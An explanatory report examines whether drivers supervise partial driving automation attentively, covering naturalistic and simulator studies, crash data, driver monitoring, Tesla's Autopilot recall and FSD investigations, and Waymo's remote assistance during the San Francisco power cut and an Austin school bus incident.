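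The other study gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half of these came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor. Drivers usually answered within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalated warnings fell by 64%, because drivers had learned how long they could wait. They also looked away and took both hands off more often around the time of each alert. (Whether better monitoring can prevent this is a separate question.)

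These drivers often nudged the wheel while still occupied with something else. A nudge could be mistaken for the start of a takeover, and three seconds is close to the average takeover time in simulators.

A larger and earlier project, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, found contrary evidence. The study, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, lent ten instrumented cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. They drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with the car both steering and controlling its speed. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but no more so when the automation was on, and their behaviour was consistent with active supervision.

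That is more than twice as many drivers as in the three IIHS studies combined, so NHTSA's results can't be dismissed. The two sets of results may differ because the researchers studied different cars or counted different activities as distraction. IIHS also looked for change over the month, which an overall average can hide. Even so, one group in the 2024 Volvo results was more distracted with automation from the start, a difference NHTSA did not find. The safest reading is that partial automation makes inattention easier, and that some drivers in some cars do pay less attention.

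Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, so a link between automation and distraction does not show that automation caused all of the distraction. For example, a driver who wants to answer a message may switch the system on to do so, but would otherwise have answered it while steering by hand.

### What simulators and roads can each show

Only five of the 129 takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used real cars. People may react more slowly in a simulator than on a motorway because nobody can get hurt. But they may also react faster, because volunteers usually expect something to happen and repeated trials give them practice. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, so the measured takeover times are less reliable than the comparisons between conditions, such as the finding that people take over more slowly when using a handheld device.

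Road studies expose drivers to real boredom and danger. Volunteers in a car full of cameras have some reason to behave well, so these studies are unlikely to exaggerate their lapses. But researchers can't make a car steer toward a barrier on a public road, and a month is too short for many serious failures to happen by chance. Footage of someone eating a sandwich at 65 mph therefore shows inattention, but not what would have happened if the system had failed.

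Road studies, though small, should count for more than simulator studies in judging whether drivers stay attentive, while simulators are better for studying how drivers recover after a failure. The combined findings are worrying because simulated takeovers are slowest when people are holding something or have their eyes closed, and the filmed Volvo drivers in the third group spent nearly a third of the time on another activity.

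### What drivers think the car can do

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and where it fails. Drivers need an accurate one to know when to watch most closely, but theirs are often wrong.

When a driver makes small steering adjustments within the lane, some partial automation systems stay on and others switch off. Most owners believe theirs stays on, whether or not it does, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. An owner who is wrong about this could edge away from a lorry and not realise that the car had stopped steering. Drivers whose systems did stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in conditions that would worry a typical driver, though they may behave differently on the road.

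An older IIHS survey found that regular users of systems from Tesla, General Motors and Nissan often treated their cars as self-driving. They also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on (Reuters, *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving*, 2022).

Interviews help to separate ignorance from deliberate misuse. A 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues drew on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its Full Self-Driving. According to a summary in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), some users knowingly broke the rules and found the check for hands on the wheel easy to get around. Others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Better information could help the second group but would do little for the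 first, which would include Jon McNeill, the Tesla president who missed his exits.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that over-trust comes from the conditions drivers work under rather than from individual recklessness, since owners can't see how the system reaches its decisions. This seems right for drivers who misjudge the system's limits, but less so for those who knowingly defeat a safety check. Interviews also can't measure how common each type is. The 14 drivers in the IIHS Tesla study were newcomers who learned to manage the reminders within weeks, so the habit is not confined to enthusiasts who have owned the car for years.

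More recent experiments suggest that people misjudge themselves as well as the car. At Macquarie University in Australia, volunteers drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. Downes (2025) reports in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that those with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. This held for hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

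George Nasser, who led the work, attributes the mismatch to inaccurate mental models. A simpler possibility is that someone who isn't steering has more time to look around, and so may feel better informed even if they aren't looking at what matters. Whatever the cause, a driver who feels alert has no reason to pay closer attention.

The Los Angeles volunteers were similarly confident. Before the test, 90% agreed at least slightly that they trusted their own ability to take back control. Their trust in the automation fell after they saw it fail, so experiencing failures does correct people's opinions, but most owners of a reliable car will experience very few.

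Mukherjee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chu and colleagues of 26 professional safety drivers. The drivers had learned to brake or steer before the car made a mistake they expected, and they relied heavily on tips from colleagues. They probably understood how their cars behaved better than most owners do, because their cars failed more often and they had people to compare notes with. Stepping in early has a drawback for everyone else, because the company may never learn of a fault if the driver acts before it appears.

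### Whether these cars crash less

Distracted drivers could still be safer overall if the automation prevented enough crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), by Cicchino of IIHS, is the most careful attempt to find out. It compares police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues and of BMW and Mini models in 17 American states between 2013 and 2022, counting only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent, on the fast roads where people mostly use it.

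In the initial results, Nissan Rogues with partial automation hit the car in front 26% less often per mile than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking and its collision warning. They crashed after drifting out of their lane 25% less often than Rogues with only lane-departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car strays. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance.

Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where the system does little and drivers seldom use it. The reductions were larger there, at 43% and 31%, although they should have shrunk or vanished if the system were responsible. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane-departure crashes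 was greatest in the dark.

For the BMWs, adding partial automation to lane-departure prevention made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes. The estimate was 11% fewer crashes, with a wide confidence interval from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash. In an earlier field trial that she cites, Volvo drivers used their systems for between 8% and 20% of their miles on such roads, on average.

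Suppose BMW drivers used the system for 15% of those miles. If it halved the crash rate whenever it was on, the overall rate would fall by only 7.5%. If it doubled the crash rate, the overall rate would rise by 15%. Both changes are within the interval, so the BMW data provide no evidence of a benefit but are too imprecise to distinguish a very good system from a very bad one.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. IIHS's partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found fewer claims for cars with emergency braking but no significant further reduction from partial automation (IIHS, 2024). IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. The comparison may be a little unfair to newer systems, since the cars in both analyses date from 2013 to 2019.

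Evidence from 2026 has not settled how well drivers supervise partly automated cars. In May, researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors reported 57% fewer injury crashes for GM cars with automatic emergency braking and 14% fewer for those with lane-keeping assistance, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). Those features step in briefly when something is going wrong, so the results are not evidence that a system that steers all the time and encourages the driver to relax is safe.

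Harkey has since softened his position. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), he said that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried that it encourages distraction. The article gives no new crash figures to explain the change. His colleague Jessica Jermakian was blunter, saying in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute sees no benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The figures for driverless cars are much better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers, but those cars have no driver on board to supervise them.

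The other recent evidence comes from crash investigations. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that over-reliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system contributed to two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact, so neither crash provides a measure of takeover time.

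Two crashes are too few to calculate a rate, and a better count will be difficult to get. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data in a crash, so manufacturers often lack the information they are supposed to report. For many crashes, regulators therefore can't establish whether the system was on, which is what Cicchino needed to know.

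## Whether driver monitoring keeps drivers attentive

Carmakers use driver monitoring, a system of sensors and warnings, to keep drivers watching the road. The Fords in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes had it, but it prevented neither crash. The NTSB found that the monitoring did not detect glances away from the road, according to KVIA (2026). The Philadelphia driver was also intoxicated and using a phone.

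No sensor in these cars measures attention itself. Carmakers measure what the driver's hands or eyes are doing and infer the rest.

### Hands, eyes and attention

The older method uses a sensor in the steering wheel to measure torque, the turning force from the driver's hands. In the month-long IIHS study of Tesla drivers, it often warned people who were already holding the wheel. It can also miss inattention, because a driver who moves the wheel enough to avoid a warning may still be reading a phone.

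Cabin cameras measure attention more directly. According to Digital Trends (2026), Tesla's main monitor since 2024 has been a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Cameras can also look for signs of sleepiness. Morris (2023), in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks*, described a Tesla drowsiness warning based on those two signs. But a camera needs a clear view of the eyes, and Tesla's manual lists conditions in which camera monitoring does not work, including poor lighting. This limitation matters because people tend to get sleepy at night. Some drivers also deliberately defeat the monitor, whichever kind their car has.

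A driver can look straight at a stopped truck while thinking about something else. In Nordhoff and colleagues' interview study, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla users described "mind-off" and fatigued driving, yet said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot on than when driving manually. They may have been partly right, because they spent more time looking around, and other researchers have linked a wider spread of gaze to better awareness during automated driving. A monitor that required drivers to look straight ahead would therefore warn some who were supervising well and miss those who were daydreaming with their eyes on the road.

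Hands and eyes matter at different stages of a takeover, so the IIHS test protocol requires the driver's eyes to be directed at the road and their hands to be on the wheel or ready to grab it.

### From a reminder to a forced stop

The 2020 Tesla Model 3 in the IIHS study relied entirely on the torque sensor. When the sensor detected no force for a short time, the car displayed a grey hands-on-wheel icon, a flashing blue light and a message asking for a slight turn of the wheel. If the driver didn't respond soon enough, the car gave a series of stronger visual and audible alarms. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop, switched off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

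Any monitor has to allow some delay before the first warning, because good drivers check their mirrors and dashboard. If a camera permits five seconds of looking away, a car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in that time and nearly 80 more during an average takeover. If a truck was stopped 200 metres ahead when the driver looked away, the driver would take over too late to avoid it. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances but also produce more warnings about harmless ones, and drivers who get many pointless warnings have less reason to take the next one seriously.

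The forced stop mainly helps a driver who is asleep or ill. It is better than letting the car carry on, but a car stopped in a live lane is the kind of obstacle both Fords hit.

### What drivers learn from warnings

Most drivers in the Tesla study responded to the first warning. Only 72 warnings, about 2% of the total, escalated because the driver was too slow to respond. Sixteen of those led to a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of the 16.

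It is doubtful that the reminders kept drivers attentive. Drivers ended the reminders about half a second faster after the first week and took their hands off the wheel again sooner once the alerts stopped. They also grew less attentive around each alert, including in the ten seconds before and after it. If the reminders were restoring attention, one would expect drivers to watch the road most closely in those seconds.

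Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, still thought the results showed that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but she argued that they have to produce the right behaviour. With a torque sensor, drivers could avoid reminders by moving the wheel, so they learned to do that.

All 14 drivers got the reminders, so the study can't show whether they would have behaved worse without them. It also tested a torque sensor, and drivers may find it harder to satisfy a camera without looking at the road.

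The Volvo study comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because the third group of drivers had a newer version of the attention reminders. That group's distraction was high but did not grow over the month, which could suggest that the new reminders helped. But the researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, and Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they could not be sure the software was responsible for any of the differences.

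Most carmakers were not using the better methods. IIHS first rated the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024, testing 14 systems from nine brands. To get a good rating, a system had to monitor both gaze and hand position and use several kinds of escalating alert, among other requirements. No system earned a good rating, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, systems from General Motors and Nissan were rated marginal, and the other 11, including BlueCruise and both of Tesla's, were rated poor.

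The ratings compare features against a list of requirements and do not measure crashes, so a poor rating does not prove that a system is dangerous. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* notes that the Tesla software it tested predated the company's December 2023 recall. In each category, at least one system did well, so carmakers already knew how to build each safeguard. After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB called for federal performance standards and for monitors that better detect distraction.

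### Showing drivers what the car sees

A warning gets a driver to look up but does not help them work out what is going on. The car could instead show the driver which vehicles and pedestrians it has detected.

*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), in *Human Factors*, tested this idea in complex urban environments. Drivers who received the car's view of the scene switched off the automation on their own initiative less often, and they were no slower to respond when they had to take over. A delay would have suggested that the extra information reassured them too much.

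Fewer interventions are an improvement only when the car was coping without them, but the benefit can be considerable. In the earlier example of a driver who catches 99% of failures, needless overrides did more harm than the failures the driver missed. A driver who can see that the car has detected a cyclist has one less reason to take the wheel.

The approach is weaker when the car misperceives the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies silent failures, in which a Level 2 car makes such a mistake but keeps driving without prompting the driver to take over. If the car has failed to detect a stopped truck, the truck will be missing from its display too. An attentive driver could notice the mismatch and brake, but someone who had come to watch the display instead of the road would see an empty lane and could easily make an omission error by failing to act.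 Wang and colleagues put 48 people in a simulator with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, to test interfaces meant to help drivers anticipate such failures.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

American regulators have spent more than five years examining whether Tesla does enough to keep its drivers attentive. NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes that had warning lights, flares or cones.

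NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency examined 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the records had too little information, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Another 145 involved cars leaving the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. At least 13 crashes were fatal, and NHTSA thought foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in them.

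NHTSA argued that Autopilot was easy to switch on and controlled much of the driving, which made drivers confident, but that its checks on those drivers were weak. The agency said this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

The 211 frontal collisions fit that argument well. The 111 accidental switch-offs fit it less well, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering may be watching the road the whole time. Better eye monitoring would not correct that belief, but a clearer signal that Autosteer had switched off might. Because the 467 crashes are a count rather than a rate, they cannot show whether drivers using Autopilot crashed more often per mile than they would have without it.

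On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but according to Digital Trends it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and described the recall as voluntary. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that made visual alerts more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. According to Teslarati, the update also added checks, including when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

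NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a review of the remedy the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the update, none with reported injuries, and mentions concerns from the agency's own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

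Twenty crashes in about four months, among two million cars, is not enough to judge whether the update worked. NHTSA needed to compare cars before and after the update. In May 2024 it asked Tesla for that comparison, including data on crashes and hands-on-wheel warnings, according to The Washington Times (2024).

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). This completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

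### When the cameras cannot see

Drivers also rely on the car to warn them when its vision is failing, and NHTSA is investigating those warnings separately. In March 2026 it upgraded an inquiry into Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are different products, so findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

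Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead. Glare, dust or fog can blind a camera, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the view has deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

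A driver watching the road could still have braked in some of these cases, since people can often tell when they are driving into glare. But a driver who has learned to wait for an alert would get it too late or not at all. Driver monitoring does not solve this problem, because the fault would be in how the car checks itself.

Tesla began developing an improved version of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is trying to determine which cars have the update and how well it works.

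### Tesla's defence

Tesla says it has told drivers plainly and repeatedly that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. The company has argued this to regulators and in court, Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The argument has some force, since the product's full name is now Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and the interviews with owners showed that some people knowingly misuse it. But it has not always succeeded in court. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash.

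The company has also sent drivers a mixed message. When someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to Digital Trends. Telling drivers to pay attention also does little to prevent the vigilance decrement, which affects even motivated people.

Tesla also says that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. If that is true, it is an important point in the system's favor, because a list of crashes leaves out the ones the system prevented. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a very small number. However, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from consistently identifying every relevant crash, and the agency thinks some went unreported.

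Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the analysis behind Tesla's claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. Markey has long criticized the company, but Cicchino's study of Nissans showed that the objection to simple comparisons is sound. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on similar roads.

Even a low crash rate would not show whether driver monitoring works, because the rate depends on both the car and the driver. Drivers may be supervising well, or the car may fail so rarely that it hardly matters when they don't.

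Public crash records are of limited help. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and at 65 mph a car travels nearly 900 metres in that time. After a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey in August 2026 and killed another driver, the company's report listed the system as engaged, but the Tesla's driver may have taken over before the car left the road. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026) also reports that Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) also found redacted records in November.

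### Sleeping drivers and the Fairfield crash

Sleep ought to be the easiest lapse for a camera to detect, since the driver's eyes stay closed. In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, describes a letter in which the Illinois congressman asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's cabin camera. Another driver, filmed in July on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia, appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h with two children in the car.

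Videos like these can't establish how common the problem is. People post them because they are startling, a few could be staged, and a short clip does not show whether an alarm went off a moment later. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla says both of its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

Tesla's response to detected drowsiness has also worried regulators. A 2025 software update reportedly showed some drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, told Tesla that the feature could encourage over-reliance and promote the system to people who might not be able to supervise it. The prompt has some merit, because a sleepy person steering by hand may drift into another lane, and a car that holds its lane is safer for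 the next few minutes. But steering is one of the few things keeping that person awake, and Tesla could as easily have used the message to tell them to pull over.

The most serious recent case happened just before midnight on 13 October 2026, on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Highway patrol officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones to deal with an earlier fatal crash. Dashcam footage shows a Tesla driving past the flares and cones and into the back of a parked patrol car. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, two officers standing behind the car ran clear. Two more inside it were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. The Tesla's driver had minor injuries, and investigators said he was not inebriated.

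The rest comes from the driver, who told officers that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. He may well be telling the truth, but he had just hit a police car and had an obvious reason to mention the automation. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on at impact, and the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) adds that the patrol did not say whether the system had been on throughout.

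The crash resembles one in Fullerton in June 2024, when a Tesla hit a police car at another marked emergency scene and an officer had to jump out of the way. The driver admitted to using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Police did not confirm which system was on in that case either.

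The Fairfield car's data logs could show whether the system was on. If it was off, the crash was an ordinary case of a driver falling asleep at the wheel. If it was on, the car failed to stop for a row of flares and a parked vehicle with its lights flashing. Investigators would then also need to know whether the monitor had detected that the driver was asleep, and how long before the impact it began to warn him.

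## Remote staff who support driverless cars

A robotaxi has no driver, so when its software can't determine what to do, the car sends a question to staff in an office. This works only if someone is free to answer and answers correctly. Too few staff were free in San Francisco in December 2025, and a staff member gave a wrong answer in Austin in January 2026.

### One request from start to finish

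A Waymo car that comes up behind a delivery van blocking its lane may slow or stop and send a question to remote staff. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, an available agent certified for that type of question looks at the camera views and answers or suggests a path. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room and rejoined the traffic as the agent had suggested.

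Waymo says its cars sometimes send requests to remote staff as an extra check, even when the software could confidently proceed, so a request does not always mean the car is stuck.

Some agents also respond to crashes. When a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica school in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

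The situations in which cars need remote help change as the software improves. At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and steering around things. These percentages don't show how far the total number of requests fell.

### Delay, limited view and remote driving

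The picture a remote assistant sees is already slightly old when it arrives, and the assistant's answer takes time to travel back to the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained figures for these delays from several companies. Motional's average was 300 milliseconds from car to assistant and 80 in the other direction. A car doing 30 mph travels about five metres in the combined 380 milliseconds. May Mobility, another driverless car company, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds one way, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

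For remote assistance these delays are usually tolerable. Motional says its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help.

Sending a better picture can make the delay worse. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites tests on wireless networks in which higher-resolution images took longer to arrive. Remote operators also can't feel the car move and often can't hear what is around it. In an earlier project the paper describes, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. They wanted an all-round view and were unsure when a truck could take over again.

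According to Tesla's letter, the company's assistants can tell a car to move a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems. If none of that works, they can ask to drive it remotely, within the 10 mph limit. The car's system has to grant access, and Tesla checks the quality of the connection first. Waymo says it has never used remote driving.

Tesla's cap is close to the limit proposed by Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a prominent critic of the industry. Colley and colleagues cite work in which Cummings and others concluded that a remote takeover could be safe only below 10 mph or once the car had pulled onto the shoulder. They thought it unsafe to expect someone in an office to take control of a fast-moving car within seconds.

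Tesla argues that remote driving should be allowed because a stuck car would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to move it. The San Francisco Fire Department's deputy chief of operations said that Waymo's remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Slow remote driving might clear the road sooner if the connection is good and an operator is free.

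### How much help 70 people can give

The average number of assistants busy at any moment is:

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. No company has published its request rate, so the rates here are illustrative. If each car sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent half a minute, an average of 25 of the 70 agents are busy. At three requests an hour, Waymo would need 75 agents, about five more than it has on duty.

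Seventy agents can supply 4,200 minutes of help an hour, or 1.4 minutes for each of the 3,000 cars. In practice the limit is lower, because requests don't arrive evenly, not every agent is certified for every question, and the 70 include the team that handles collisions and talks to the police. On the other hand, some of the cars are parked or charging at any given time.

Waymo's mileage gives another rough limit. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If all 70 agents worked without a pause and took half a minute to answer each question, they could handle 8,400 questions an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The real rate of answered questions must be lower, but it could be anywhere from one every few miles to one every few thousand.

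Futurism reports that Cummings thinks companies keep the rate of requests secret because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions before an agent answers. It also says that requests per mile have fallen and that publishing the figures would help competitors.

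Waymo is right that a raw count could mislead, but Markey had also asked what share of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, even though it would exclude the questions the car resolved alone. Cummings may be right about the motive, but secrecy is weak evidence of a high rate, because a company with a low rate might also want to hide it from rivals.

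The formula also shows why an ordinary day is a poor test of staffing. Suppose the traffic lights fail in a city with 800 of the 3,000 cars. Each of these cars sends six requests per hour of driving, and each request takes a minute because the scene is dark and crowded. These requests would occupy 80 agents. The other 2,200 cars, still sending one request per hour, would need 18 more, leaving the desk 28 people short.

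A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue doesn't grow forever. With these numbers, it levels off when each car waits about four minutes for an answer. If agents took requests in the order they arrived, cars in every other city would wait about four minutes too, because all the cities share one pool of agents.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems until about 5 pm. Then requests rose far above the usual volume, agents fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections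 waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. Some accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of cars there. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent.

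The power cut broadly fits the calculation, but the numbers are puzzling. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed one half-minute answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of agents' time. Even if half of those requests had arrived in the last hour before the suspension, they would have kept only 29 agents busy, so a team of 70 should have coped.

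Answers may have taken much longer than half a minute. At two minutes each, Waymo would have needed 117 agents for the same busy hour. Cars that got stuck may also have sent requests without ever crossing, and ordinary Saturday evening traffic may already have kept many of the agents busy. Waymo has not published the figures needed to check these explanations.

More agents would not have prevented all of the delay, because some cars had trouble reaching them. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson linked some late confirmations to poor local connections, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

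Two months later, Waymo told Markey that its cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for advice. But according to its filing on the power cut, a car that asked about a dark signal stayed where it was until an agent was available to reply, so for those cars the human was in the loop in the strict sense.

The emergency services had to wait in a separate queue. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

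Overload at the desk cannot explain one of the city's cases, which happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's timeline largely supports him. Its cars were detecting dark signals from noon, but the company took nearly six hours to suspend the service. One of its first remedies was an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. The software also contributed, because the cars were following a cautious rule from the company's early days, when it had fewer cars.

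Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, asks whether a car that pauses until help comes counts as Level 4. A Level 4 system is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop without human help, and the middle of a junction is not a safe place to stop. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is hard if each remote agent deals with one car at a time.

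Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests to remote staff. This reduces the staff's workload but also removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle junctions with unlit traffic lights well on their own. Their 7,000 crossings of such junctions are some evidence that they do. Zoox instead reduces the number of cars available for rides when its remote staff are too busy.

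At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. One of its directors, Chinmay Jain, said having agents in the Philippines "had no implications" for what happened and that the company could add agents as demand rose. Jain is probably right about the location, because a shortage of agents causes the same backlog wherever they sit. But the company gave no figure for extra staff and, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Cummings argues that the power cut shows why remote operations need regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California has since begun requiring a hotline that reaches a person within 30 seconds.

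### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to stay where it was. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No" while the car was still waiting. The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt.

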